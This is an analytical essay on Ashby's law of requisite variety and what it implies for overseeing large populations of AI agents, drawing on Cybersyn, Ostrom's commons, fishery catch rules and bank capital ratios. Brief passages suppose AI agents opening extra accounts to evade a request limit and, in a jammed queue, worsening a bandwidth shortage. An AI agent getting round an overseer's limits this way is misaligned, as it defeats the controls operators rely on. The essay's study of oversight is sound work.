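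The cellar vent example suggests that the argument is weaker than it looks. Over several years of irregular weather, shutting the vent would replace a complicated temperature record with a flat one, so Δ could be thousands of bits. But a vent that is always shut takes only a few bits to describe, so it can't share more than a few bits with the weather. The formula gives this combination a tiny probability mainly because any particular complicated world is improbable. Every pair with an equally complicated world is improbable for the same reason, including pairs in which the regulator has a detailed model. As Ruffini notes, the probability is based only on the record with the regulator on. Somebody who has also seen the record with it off already knows that the world is complicated, so has no reason to prefer explanations that include a model.

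### Agents that can reach many goals

The most convincing arguments for an internal model, including Wentworth's, start from a regulator that has to cope with many different tasks. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that agents that can adapt to a wide range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it. In 2025 Richens and colleagues published a theorem that applies to agents that can reach many goals requiring several steps.

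The later proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can choose between two goals, that a button works at most 30 times in 100 presses or that it works more than 30 times. The agent can't affect whether any one press works, so a competent agent chooses the more likely goal. An experimenter can vary the number 30 until the agent's choice changes. If the agent always chooses correctly, the number where its choice changes gives the button's probability of working, to within about one percentage point. Repeating this for other actions and situations gradually reveals the agent's model of its environment.

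The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the environment's current state and that the environment's rules don't change. It doesn't apply to agents that are competent only at goals one step away, which need not have a model of the environment. Most thermostats are like this, since they have one goal and do well enough by responding to the latest reading.

### Must a regulator be able to predict the system?

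Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the 1970 paper, connects it with later work on chaos and information. He counts the inherent difficulty of prediction among the main lessons of twentieth-century mathematics and physics. Together with the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, this suggests a pessimistic argument about AI agents:

1. Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
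2. A regulator that is a model of a system can predict what the system will do.
3. No regulator can predict what a large population of interacting AI agents will do.
4. Therefore, no regulator of such a population can be good.

The conclusion follows if "model" means the same thing throughout. But the theorem supports the first premise only if a model is any function from the system's states to responses, and such a function need not predict anything. In the three-row game, D could choose the row by throwing a die. R would still win every round, because it sees the row before it responds, without being able to predict the next one. If "model" means something that can predict the system's behaviour, the second premise is true by definition, but the theorem no longer supports the first.

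The word "good" in the first premise is also a problem, because the theorem is about regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome. An institution usually aims only to keep harm within tolerable limits, and Conant and Ashby prove nothing about regulators that are just good enough to do that.

Someone could defend the first premise with the theorems about agents that have many goals. An overseer of AI agents might have many goals, because legislators can change their minds about what counts as harm. It would then need a fuller picture of the agents than it would to enforce one fixed rule. An AI judge would likewise need more information if nobody had settled in advance what it would have to decide. But the model in Wentworth's theorem consists of probabilities for the system's state given the evidence so far, and the model in the 2025 theorem consists of probabilities for what follows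 each action. Neither has to allow a confident prediction, just as someone who knows that all six faces of a die are equally likely still can't predict the next throw.

The third premise is plausible for the detailed behaviour of a large population, but less plausible as a claim about all of its behaviour. The operator of a job queue might not know which agents will flood it tomorrow, but still be fairly sure that limiting requests would reduce the load.

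### Forecasts and response models

The operator has what can be called a *response model*, a model of how the outcome responds to the regulator's own actions. It differs from a *forecast*, which is a prediction of what the system will do. In the water bath, the next deviation is

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

where u(t) is the heater's action, b is how much each unit of that action changes the temperature, and w(t) is the random shock. A forecast is about w and a response model is about b.

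A regulator can have an accurate model of how its actions affect the system without being able to forecast shocks, and it can forecast shocks without having such a model. A heater with an accurate value of b and a gain of 1 holds the variance at s², the variance of a single shock, even though nobody can forecast the shocks. A heater that forecasts every shock perfectly but has the wrong sign for b doubles each shock instead of cancelling it. This adds 4s² to the variance every round, whereas doing nothing would add only s².

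The response model can often be rough. For example, a heated bath without delay can stay stable even if the heater is much more powerful than the designer believes. A regulator like Ashby's homeostat, which tries different settings until one works and then keeps it, can start with no response model.

Delay makes forecasts more important. A response that takes three rounds to take effect has to suit the conditions at that time, so the regulator needs to predict about three rounds ahead. A slow regulator of a fast system may therefore need good forecasts where a faster regulator could manage without them.

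If a harm is irreversible, the regulator has to foresee the danger or rely on buffering. Designing a buffer requires only a rough estimate of how severe the disturbances could be. Someone insulating a cellar has to know how cold the winters get, but not which nights will be the coldest.

An advocate of the pessimistic argument could rightly reply that a response model is also a prediction, because it predicts how the outcome will change if the regulator acts in a certain way. Such predictions are fairly safe for a water bath, because water doesn't change its behaviour to evade the heater's effect, but AI agents might change theirs to evade a regulator. If an operator limits the number of requests from each account, agents trying to complete their jobs could open more accounts, and the limit might achieve nothing.

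Conant and Ashby allow for the probabilities of the system's states to shift slowly. The best function from states to responses then shifts too, so the regulator needs a model that changes over time, and the theorem holds only over periods in which the probabilities are roughly constant. If agents adapt faster than the operator can learn how they respond, a reliable model of their responses may be as hard to obtain as a forecast.

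Old records may not help the operator much, because a good regulator's actions cancel the disturbances and leave little visible relationship between action and outcome, as with Friedman's perfect economic policy. The operator could get better evidence by imposing the limit on a randomly chosen tenth of the agents and comparing their traffic with everyone else's, without forecasting what any of them would do. The comparison could still overstate how much the limit reduces total traffic, because the other agents might use the bandwidth that the limited ones had given up.

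## How a small regulator can hold a larger system

A regulator can know exactly how its actions affect a system and still be unable to act often enough. For example, an operator might be sure that suspending faulty agents would help, but have time to suspend only one a minute while ten more go wrong. Ashby deals with this problem in the last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which concern regulators much smaller than the systems they regulate, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump.

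### An absolute limit

Size alone doesn't make a system hard to regulate. A thousand identical machines that start in the same state and receive the same inputs have no more variety than one machine. Ashby thinks people blame size because it is easy to notice and because larger systems usually face a greater variety of disturbances, since each part may be exposed to its own outside influences.

The law of requisite variety puts an absolute limit on how much a regulator of fixed capacity can regulate, however its parts are arranged. Ashby compares this with the statistician Ronald Fisher's discovery that even the cleverest analyst can extract only a limited amount of information from a set of data. For example, an ecologist with limited capacity can concentrate on viral or bacterial infections, but either choice leaves other diseases unchecked.

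Ashby applied this limit to a dictator when he remarked that Hitler's regulatory power came to "1 man-power". The remark concerns only what a dictator can regulate personally. His ministries and police may regulate far more, but they do so with their own capacity, mostly through decisions he never hears about. A dictator can still do enormous harm, because a single order can affect millions of people without containing much variety.

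A regulator's real capacity may also be smaller than it looks. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and count only what it will do towards the variety that Ashby's law requires. A safety inspector who can legally close any factory, but would never close the town's largest employer, has fewer responses than the rules allow.

### Tolerating more and finding constraints

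The simplest way to bring a task within a regulator's capacity is to accept a wider range of outcomes. Suppose that, without heating, the weather would leave a greenhouse anywhere between 0 and 24 °C, and that each heater setting warms it by a fixed amount. Keeping the temperature within a 2 °C band takes at least 12 settings, while a 6 °C band takes only four. With the wider band, though, plants that need a steadier temperature may die. Ashby calls this lowering of standards "somewhat trivial", which is true of the mathematics. In an institution it can be the hardest choice of all, because the people who save effort are often not the ones who live with the worse outcomes.

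A regulator can sometimes keep its standards because the disturbances vary less than they first appear to. Suppose a caretaker looks after 20 rooms, each either warm enough or too cold. If the rooms vary independently, they can form about a million patterns, or 20 bits. But if the caretaker finds that all the rooms get cold together whenever the wind blows from the north, there are only two patterns, and one switch on a central boiler is enough.

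This is a constraint, and Ashby thought that finding one could turn an impossible task into a possible one. But somebody has to find the constraint, and regulation then depends on it continuing to hold. If one tenant starts leaving the windows open, the caretaker's switch can warm that room only by overheating the other 19. Patterns in the weather are also safer to rely on than patterns in how people behave when they stand to gain by changing their behaviour.

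### Repetition

Ashby pays most attention to one constraint, which is that the same kinds of disturbance keep coming back. A cough removes specks of dust throughout a lifetime, and a coastal lifeboat goes out again and again. In his example, a water bath may meet a draught, sunshine or a cold object, and each has its own correct response. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. Nobody could write out a separate plan for each of them, but a machine with a three-line rule can answer them all:

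- If there is a draught, make response α.
- If there is sunshine, make response β.
- If there is a cold object, make response γ.

With three responses, there are 27 possible rules of this kind, so picking the right one takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. The sequence of 400 events can have up to 634 bits of variety. The machine has to handle all of that variety, as the law of requisite variety requires, but its owner has to supply only the 4.75 bits, even if the machine runs for a million events.

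The machine has no response to a fourth kind of disturbance, and if its rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time. It is also no use for an event that happens only once. Ashby gives the example of an observatory preparing for a supernova, which the director is unlikely to see twice. The director has to plan separately for each part of the sky, for day and night, and for different kinds of light.

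Success over many events also has to be defined separately from success in a single event. Ashby points out that winning with one lottery ticket out of three is a good result, but being acquitted on only one murder charge out of three is not.

### Dividing the system or adding capacity

A large task becomes much easier if the system divides into parts that barely affect one another. Ashby imagines a machine with 50 inputs, each of which can take 25 values. There are about 10⁷⁰ combinations, so trying them all at a million per second would take more than 10⁵⁶ years. But if each input affects only its own part, and each part can be tested separately, finding the right values takes at most 25 tries per input, or 1,250 in total.

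Most of the world divides up in this way, and people tend to take this for granted. Ashby asks the reader to imagine that turning a page of his book changed the lights, set the table moving and altered the speed of the clock. He thought no organised life could survive in a world where everything affected everything else.

Dividing a system works only if the parts are separate, and keeping them separate leaves some capacity unused. If a company gives each team its own computers, a rush of jobs from one team can't delay the others. But one team's computers will sometimes sit idle while another team waits.

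The remaining option is to increase the regulator's capacity, usually by hiring more people or giving them better communications. The increase has to come where capacity is lowest. Ashby's general would gain little from more signallers, because the bottleneck is how fast he can dictate orders. New staff also use up some of the capacity they bring, because they have to coordinate with everyone else. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 20 people form 190.

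### Amplifying regulation

A crane driver lifts a locomotive by moving a handle. Fuel supplies all the energy that raises the load, and the handle only directs that energy. Ashby compares this to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him. The crane creates no energy, but it is still useful for loading a ship.

Ashby argues that regulation can be amplified in the same sense. Suppose the owner of a water bath has to raise or lower its temperature 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice of 1 bit, so a year's corrections total 36,500 bits. If choosing and assembling the parts of a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat supplies more than 36 times as much regulation in its first year as the owner put into making it.

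After ten days, the thermostat has saved as many bits as its design required. If conditions changed so much that the owner had to redesign it every week, he would use 1,000 bits to save 700, and would do better to adjust the heater by hand. Amplification therefore depends on the disturbances staying much the same for long enough that the regulator saves more bits than its design required.

In another example, 20 men try to keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity. If every room needs a correction every ten minutes, each man has to make one every six seconds, which is hopeless. They may succeed if they become mechanics and look after 2,000 air conditioners instead. If each conditioner breaks down once a year, each mechanic has about two repairs a week.

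Each conditioner now senses the state of its room and selects the response without a mechanic's help. People still have to choose the target temperature, install suitable machines, notice when one fails and repair it. Ashby's law applies to these jobs too. Twenty mechanics can cope with scattered breakdowns, but not with a design flaw that stops all 2,000 conditioners on the same hot day.

A regulator that builds another regulator also leaves much of the design to other sources. Ashby describes a man who protects his equipment from hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second by picking one of three stabilisers from a catalogue, a choice of only 1.58 bits. The rest of the design comes from the manufacturer, so he depends on the manufacturer's competence and honesty.

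Mammals' genes do something similar. They build simple regulators in the embryo, and after birth these use information from the animal's surroundings to help develop the brain into a much better regulator. The adult can do more than its genes could have specified, so its genes don't determine everything it will do. Ashby asks whether people could use this method to build a regulator with much more than human capacity and apply it to the ills of society. He ends the book by claiming that intellectual power can be amplified too, because solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer.

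### Beer's model of an organisation

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and operations researcher, applied Ashby's ideas to companies and governments. Managers always face more variety than they can handle, so he looked for ways to reduce the variety that reaches them (attenuation) and to increase the variety of their responses (amplification). For example, a monthly sales summary attenuates variety by turning thousands of transactions into a few figures, while a price list amplifies the manager's responses by letting shop assistants answer thousands of customers without asking the manager.

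Both have drawbacks. The designer of a summary must decide what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter, and a price list doesn't help a customer with an unusual request. shiftN's *Systems Library* describes Beer's complaint that society had come to rely on reducing variety by default, which limited people's freedom to choose. For example, an official who gives everyone the same form saves the office work partly by making things harder for the people who have to fill it in.

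Beer's viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and also tried to apply to the Chilean economy as a whole, describes five functions that any organisation needs in order to survive in changing surroundings:

- System 1 is the units that do the organisation's work, such as the wards of a hospital.
- System 2 stops those units from getting in one another's way, for instance through a shared timetable for the operating theatres.
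- System 3 runs the organisation from day to day by allocating money and staff, setting targets and auditing the units.
- System 4 watches the outside world and plans for the future.
- System 5 sets policy and balances present needs against future ones.

The companion volume, *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), uses Ashby's concept of variety to state that each channel between these functions must be able to carry information faster than its source produces it, or the excess is lost.

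Each unit in System 1 of the model is itself a viable system with the same five functions. A ward has its own timetable and plans, and the hospital is in turn one unit of a health service. Reports get shorter on the way up and instructions get more detailed on the way down, so a hospital director can leave most of a ward's variety to the ward.

System 2 matters because units that each do their job well can still disrupt one another. *The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency* simulates two teams that adjust to each other's work using three-week-old information and overcorrect by 5 per cent each time. Their swings grow to 2.7 times the original size. When both teams follow a slowly changing published schedule instead, they settle down.

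Summaries can also hide an emergency. The average waiting time across 20 wards may look normal even when one ward can no longer cope. Beer therefore added an alarm called an *algedonic* signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It goes off when a unit performs significantly worse or better than expected given its capabilities. If nobody deals with the cause within a set time, the alarm passes to the next level up without waiting for the ordinary reports. The threshold is hard to set. If each of 1,000 units raises one false alarm every 100 days, and nobody clears them lower down, the people at the top get ten a day and may start to ignore them.

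The writer Dan Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, gives a controller three choices when a system becomes more complicated: get smarter, make the system simpler, or give up controlling it in that much detail. He suspects that many people who claim to be getting smarter are really giving up control, for example by hiring professional managers and delegating to them. He also says that the variety of the system and its regulator will come into balance anyway, in either a "nice way" or a "nasty way".

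Davies starts from an overstated version of Ashby's law, in which the controller must be as complex as the system. His claim about balance also goes further than the mathematics supports. The law implies only that when a regulator has too little variety, outcomes will vary more than its owner wants. An organisation in that position might collapse or perform badly for decades.

### Many small responses and one large disturbance

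The 20 mechanics might have enough variety to handle a year's separate breakdowns but still be unable to cope when every conditioner stops at once. *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) extends Ashby's law to cover such cases. Its multi-scale law requires a regulator to have enough variety at each scale. The scale of a behaviour is the number of parts that act together to produce it.

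Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, use the example of two people moving a couch. Suppose the couch has to go left or right, with equal probability, and each person can step either way. If the two can't coordinate, their steps are independent. The first column below gives the entropy of the pair of steps, and the second gives the mutual information between the two steps, which measures how strongly they depend on each other.

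| | Both steps together | Shared by the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| What the couch requires | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two people who can't coordinate | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Two people who step together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The uncoordinated pair have more variety than the couch requires, so they pass Ashby's original test. They fail at the larger scale because they step independently of each other. The coordinated pair pass at both scales, although they could still go left when they should go right.

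Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove this for systems with any number of parts. They pair each part of the regulator with what it must respond to, then divide the regulator and its environment into groups, one cut at a time. Complexity at the first scale is the entropy of the whole. At each later scale, it is the mutual information between the two groups separated by the latest cut. If every part of the regulator has a distinct response to each thing it must respond to, the regulator must be at least as complex as the environment at every scale, provided both are cut the same way.

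They also prove that the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the parts' separate entropies. In the couch example this total is 2 bits for either pair, so the coordinated pair gain 1 bit of joint action by giving up 1 bit of independence. An earlier review, *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019), illustrates the trade-off with a factory. Workers on an assembly line can make huge numbers of identical cars, while the same people working independently could make many different things but only a few of each. New machinery or more workers can increase both quantity and variety.

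The review also contrasts vaccination with the care of individual patients. A large central organisation suits vaccination, which is nearly the same for everybody, but patients with different illnesses need local staff who can make different decisions. Similarly, a hundred supervisors who can each suspend one AI agent may cope well with unrelated faults. But if ten thousand agents all start selling the same shares at once, halting all trading would work better, even though choosing between "halt" and "continue" takes only 1 bit.

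### Is a hierarchy limited by the person at its top?

Large groups are usually coordinated by putting somebody in charge, which Bar-Yam argues in *Complexity Rising* limits what their members can do together. He imagines a strict hierarchy, in which two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share. Any coordination between the main divisions must then pass through the person at the top, so it can be no more complex than that person can handle. In his view, a hierarchy increases the scale of one individual's behaviour but not its complexity.

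Part of this argument is sound. If the general's orders are the only information two wings of an army have in common, the mutual information between their actions can't exceed the information in those orders. For Ashby's general, that limit is 360,000 bits a day, however many soldiers he has.

The limit is much weaker for coordination within a division. Suppose a leader has two deputies, each deputy has two workers, and each manager can issue 10 bits of instructions an hour. If the leader uses 4 bits to align the two halves, each deputy passes those on and has 6 bits left to coordinate his own pair. The workers then carry out 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 bits of coordinated behaviour an hour, more than any one manager could specify. Bar-Yam assigns local coordination to lower managers, so he goes too far when he concludes that a group under one person's control can't behave in a more complex way than that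 person. *polycentric control and requisite variety* (2023) makes the related point that no layer of an organisation can handle a complex situation alone, so skill depends on how well the layers work together.

People and machines can also coordinate without a boss by responding to the same thing. In one of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's examples, two thermostats each respond to their own room. If both rooms get cold at once, both heaters come on, although the thermostats exchange no messages. A cold night can coordinate the heating in a million houses in the same way. But a shared signal can just as easily coordinate the wrong behaviour. The agents in Anthropic's jammed queue all responded to the same shortage of bandwidth, and their combined responses made it worse.

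Bar-Yam accepts that sideways links let real organisations avoid the limit, and that markets can coordinate suppliers and customers whom no individual could direct. He thinks modern societies have recently become too complex for one person to handle, which would explain why centrally planned economies failed and companies have removed layers of management.

This historical claim depends on how much one person can handle, and Bar-Yam's only figure for that is a very loose upper bound. He estimates that one person could communicate at most about a million CD-ROMs of information to another in a lifetime. Over 80 years, that is roughly 2 million bits a second, about 250,000 times the rate at which Ashby's general dictates. An organisation could be far too complex for the general and still fall well below this bound. Bar-Yam also cites food shortages in communist countries, which are consistent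 with overloaded planners, but poor incentives for farmers and shops could have caused them even if the planners had spare capacity.

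## How human institutions have regulated what they could not predict

Chile's government employed Stafford Beer from 1971 to 1973 to help run its nationalised industries. The result, Project Cybersyn, is the best-known attempt to apply Ashby's law to an economy. Three other cases cover longer periods: local fisheries and irrigation, international catch limits, and bank regulation.

### Project Cybersyn

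By the end of 1971, President Salvador Allende's government had taken over Chile's major mining firms and 68 other companies and was struggling to find competent managers for them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official at the state development agency, wrote to Beer for advice. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes the system they built.

The essential variable was production in each nationalised factory. Engineers chose about five indicators per plant and set an acceptable range for each. One indicator, "social unease", was the share of employees absent that day. Factories sent their figures to Santiago daily by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages. Chile had few computers, and the project got time on only one.

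A program called Cyberstride discarded the figures that were within range. It also classified each unusual figure as a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend, as Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*. Its alerts were Beer's algedonic signals, which were supposed to give the factory's manager a fixed time to respond before anyone higher up heard of the problem.

The alerts never worked as Beer intended. On the first computer, jobs waited more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a sceptical review of Medina's book, concludes that the alerts still came too late to give early warning. Staff also told the factory, the telex room and the project's director at the same time, so factory managers had no chance to act before the director heard. By May 1973 the system covered 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries.

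Chile's economic statistics had taken six months to collect, but the telex network supported a daily report on data several days old. If production drifted like the water bath, with one shock of variance s² a day, cutting the delay from 180 days to four would lower the smallest achievable variance from 181s² to 5s². Only a perfect regulator could achieve that full reduction, and officials still had to work out how to use the report.

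The network's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike. Flores set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 telexes a day. The essential variable was now the supply of food, fuel and raw materials. People all over the country acted as sensors by reporting shortages and blocked roads, and the government responded by redirecting whatever transport it still had. The reports arrived almost at once, but the trucks needed time to travel. An official at the development agency credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers, though Americas Quarterly puts the opposing side at 50,000 trucks.

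Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect of the telexes. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. Edwards used monthly data on 20 sectors to estimate how much the loss of trucking should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points. But the gap between these and the other sectors could be due to chance, since about one in ten random relabellings of the sectors would produce one as big. The priority sectors also tended to have simple supply chains and military help with distribution, either of which might explain the result without the telexes. Food and beverages, which needed the most coordination, got no measurable protection.

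The government survived the strike, which ended with a political compromise that brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. The sceptical review finds no sign that Cyberstride or the control room played any part. A fast way for people to send one another written messages did help, though ordinary telegrams might have worked as well.

Cybersyn also could not control inflation, the problem that did most to undermine Allende's support. *The Debauchery of Currency and Inflation* (Edwards, 2023) reports six-month annualised inflation above 1,500 per cent, which means that prices more than quadrupled in half a year. Cybersyn's factory indicators tracked production, and no adjustment to a textile mill could have stopped the rise in prices.

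The first Cyberstride printout appeared on 21 March 1972, and the military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Those 18 months also included a failed coup and a second national truck owners' strike, but Edwards's estimates cover only the strike of October 1972. Chile can't be compared with a similar country that had no telex network, and Cybersyn was never finished, so the record can't show whether the complete system would have worked. It gives modest support to the idea that shortening a delay helps, and almost none to Beer's wider theory.

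### Many small regulators

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used Ashby's law to argue for spreading regulation among many bodies. "Designing Complexity to Govern Complexity" (1995), her chapter in the World Bank's *Property Rights and the Environment*, argues that one central authority cannot have enough different responses for resources that vary from one valley or bay to the next.

Ostrom uses the overstated form of the law, but her argument still holds under the corrected form, because it requires only that places differ in ways that affect the outcome. Suppose ten valleys each need one of four methods of sharing water. There are 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, or 20 bits. A ministry that imposes one method everywhere will get some valleys wrong unless they all need the same one. Ten local councils can cover every combination if each can choose among the four methods, which is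 2 bits per council.

Ostrom's examples show how little effort local sensing can take. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishing crews take turns at the different sites. The essential variable is each crew's access to good fishing, and the sensor is the crew whose turn it is. Anyone who takes the wrong site soon meets the crew entitled to it. If 50 boats are out, an inspector would have to check 50 sites, while each crew checks only its own. Irrigators who take turns with a canal watch each other in the same way. The next farmer is already waiting when a turn is due to end, so a complaint may follow a breach within a few minutes.

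A first offence usually draws a mild response. Ostrom explains that a neighbour who catches somebody also learns how common cheating is and why this person did it. A farmer who breaks the rules once in an emergency may need only a small fine, while one who keeps breaking them will face larger fines. The group therefore learns from small errors before they become a crisis.

Larger resources need larger bodies as well. Ostrom describes a farmer-run irrigation system with five layers of organisation, each with its own rules, because a rule that divides water well among three main branches may work badly among the farms on one channel. She also praises the United States Geological Survey, which shares the cost of groundwater studies with local users and publishes the results. This gives the users better information and leaves them to decide how to respond.

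Ostrom reports that local institutions survived, in some cases for centuries, but she derived her principles from institutions that had already lasted a long time. To judge how much the principles help, we would also need to know how many communities followed them and failed. Ostrom acknowledges that some local organisations never form, some collapse within months, and in others a local elite diverts the resources to itself. She gives few figures for catches or crops, so her evidence shows that local regulation can last, but not how well it performs compared with the alternatives.

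Fish that cross an ocean pose a different problem, because no local group can see the whole stock or limit everybody who catches it.

### Catch limits that follow the fish

Fishery scientists can't count the fish in the sea, and they are often unsure how many die naturally or how many young will survive. One solution is to agree in advance on a rule that turns survey results into a catch limit. To choose the rule, scientists build many computer models of the stock, all consistent with past data but based on different assumptions about the unknowns. They test each candidate rule in every model over several simulated decades, with realistic survey errors. They then look for a rule that performs acceptably across the whole set, so that they don't have to decide which model is true.

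The international commission that manages southern bluefin tuna adopted a rule in 2011 for adjusting its catch limit. The essential variable was the breeding stock, which overfishing had reduced to about 5 per cent of its unfished level. Every three years, the rule set a new limit based on aerial surveys of young fish off southern Australia and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. The limit could rise or fall by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time. The commission wanted a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the stock to 20 per cent of its unfished level by 2035.

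Scientists estimated in 2020 that the stock had already reached 20 per cent. By then the catch limit had risen from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647. A one-fifth cut in the limit shortly before the commission adopted the rule also helped the stock recover, as did several good years for young fish. But the rule let the catch grow without stopping the recovery, even though a change in the limit takes years to affect the number of breeding adults.

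The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland shows how a catch rule can fail when the stock is overestimated. From the late 1970s, Canada aimed to take about a fifth of the stock each year, and it estimated the stock's size from research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The trawlers were good at finding the remaining dense shoals, so their catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Canada had adopted its target before scientists began testing such rules in simulation, and a test that included this error might have revealed the danger.

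By 1989 the scientists had realised their mistake and calculated that the rule allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The government, worried about jobs, set the limit at 235,000. In July 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The commercial fishery reopened only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

The sensor failed first, and then the regulator did not use a response available to it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, Canada's effective variety, the range of limits it was willing to set, was smaller than the range it could legally set. A tested rule agreed in advance might have helped here too, because ministers would have had to break it openly.

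A survey-based rule can fail even if everyone follows it. Alaska sets its snow crab limit from an annual trawl survey of the Bering Sea. After a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019, about 10 billion crabs disappeared. The 2020 survey was cancelled because of the pandemic, so managers learned the scale of the loss only in 2021. They closed the fishery in 2022, although a closure can't lower the sea temperature.

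### The dog and the frisbee

Bank regulators try to keep banks solvent without knowing which loans or markets will go bad next. Their main protection is capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Capital is a form of buffering, since a bank with capital equal to 4 per cent of its assets can lose that much, from any cause, before it becomes insolvent. Regulators monitor capital through ratios that banks usually report every quarter. If a bank's ratio is too low, regulators can stop its dividends, order it to raise more capital or close it.

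There are two ways to calculate the ratio. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by assets that have each been multiplied by a weight, so that safe assets count for less. Suppose a bank has 4 billion dollars of capital and 100 billion of assets. Its leverage ratio is 4 per cent. If its risk weights average 40 per cent, its risk-weighted ratio is 10 per cent. If a new internal model lowers the average to 25 per cent, that ratio rises to 16 per cent without any new capital.

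Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared bank regulation with catching a frisbee in their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee without calculating its flight. It runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, and corrects its speed whenever the angle changes, which is error control. International bank regulation had instead grown more complex. The first Basel agreement, of 1988, was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616.

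Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, to see which failed in the crisis that followed. The leverage ratio distinguished the failures from the survivors to a statistically significant degree, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. Lehman Brothers, for example, reported a risk-weighted ratio of about 11 per cent shortly before its bankruptcy, well above the minimum of 4 per cent.

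They attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating many quantities from a short history. A complicated formula can fit past losses closely and still predict new ones badly, because it also fits accidents that won't recur. In one result they cite, an investor choosing among 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data before a standard optimising method could reliably beat splitting the money equally.

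The simple measure outperformed the elaborate one without contradicting the law of requisite variety. The law concerns the number of different responses a regulator can make, while most of those 616 pages concern measurement. Thousands of estimated risk weights may end up in a single number, the capital a bank must hold. More rules also don't make a supervisor more willing to close a large bank, or provide more staff to examine one.

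Extra variety in the response doesn't steady the outcome if it is unrelated to the disturbance. Two banks with identical loans can calculate different capital requirements if they use different models. In Ashby's entropy formula, this difference belongs to H(R|D), the part of the response's variety that the disturbance doesn't explain. A simple ratio may therefore give the regulator more useful variety than a complicated one. Enough capital, like any buffer, also reduces how much variety the regulator needs.

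The comparison may be skewed because, before the crisis, most large banks outside North America had to meet a risk-weighted minimum but not a leverage minimum. A ratio becomes less informative when banks manage it to satisfy a regulator, much as a perfect policy in Friedman's analysis would leave no visible trace in national income. If regulators relied on leverage alone, banks could buy riskier assets without changing their ratio, and leverage might then predict failure less well. Basel III's use of both measures therefore seems sensible.

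### Has anyone tested the law itself?

J.D.R. de Raadt published *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety: An Empirical Study* in 1987. The law is true by logic, so the study can't be strong evidence for it, but it could show that managers can use the law.

A study of this kind would be convincing about measurement if the researcher counted the disturbances and responses, fixed the amount of buffering, and predicted which departments would have the steadiest results before seeing them. In *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems*, De Raadt (1992) went on to use the law of requisite variety as a design rule for setting response times in systems that send each disturbance to the level of management best able to deal with it.

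Beer's claim is riskier than Ashby's law, because he said that the five functions in his model are necessary and sufficient for an organisation to survive. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, surveyed organisations and found that those with stronger versions of the five functions were also more viable. This is better evidence than a collection of success stories, but the survey could not include organisations that had already collapsed. Schwaninger and Scheef also knew of no published report of the model failing in use. Consultants have applied it for decades, so this suggests that people don't publish their failures.

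The lack of evidence extends beyond Beer's model. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), which applies Ashby's law to urban water systems, notes that little empirical research has tested whether institutions that match the complexity of their surroundings perform better. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) offers DNA and neurons as empirical evidence for principles it derives from the law, but these examples were chosen because they fit the principles, so they don't test them.

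### How slow these regulators are

None of the more successful regulators predicted the disturbances in detail. The tuna commission, the irrigators and the officials in Flores's emergency centre all watched a few signals and corrected what had gone wrong. They also had time to do so, because a tuna stock declines slowly and a farmer who takes an extra ten minutes of water doesn't ruin the harvest. When regulators failed, they had usually measured the wrong thing or declined to act, and having more responses on paper would not have helped.

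Chin and colleagues treat timing as part of variety, so a response that comes too late doesn't count as available. By that standard, most of these institutions would have very little variety in a system that runs at software speed. The agents in Anthropic's jammed queue set up programs that polled it 30 times a second. The table shows how many times one such program could poll the queue during each regulator's delay.

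| Regulator | Delay | Polls by one program |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigator waiting for a turn | 1 minute | 1,800 |
| Cybersyn's daily figures | 1 day | 2.6 million |
| Bank supervisor reading quarterly reports | 90 days | 233 million |
| Tuna commission resetting the catch | 3 years | 2.8 billion |

Changing the rules takes longer still. The Basel leverage minimum, a response to the crisis of 2007 and 2008, took effect in 2018.

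The number of polls exaggerates the difference, because most polls change nothing. A fairer comparison is between the regulator's delay and the time the system takes to get into serious trouble. Southern bluefin tuna take roughly ten years to mature, so a catch limit reset every three years can keep up with them. If a population of agents could go badly wrong in a minute, a regulator would have to respond within 18 seconds to keep the same ratio.

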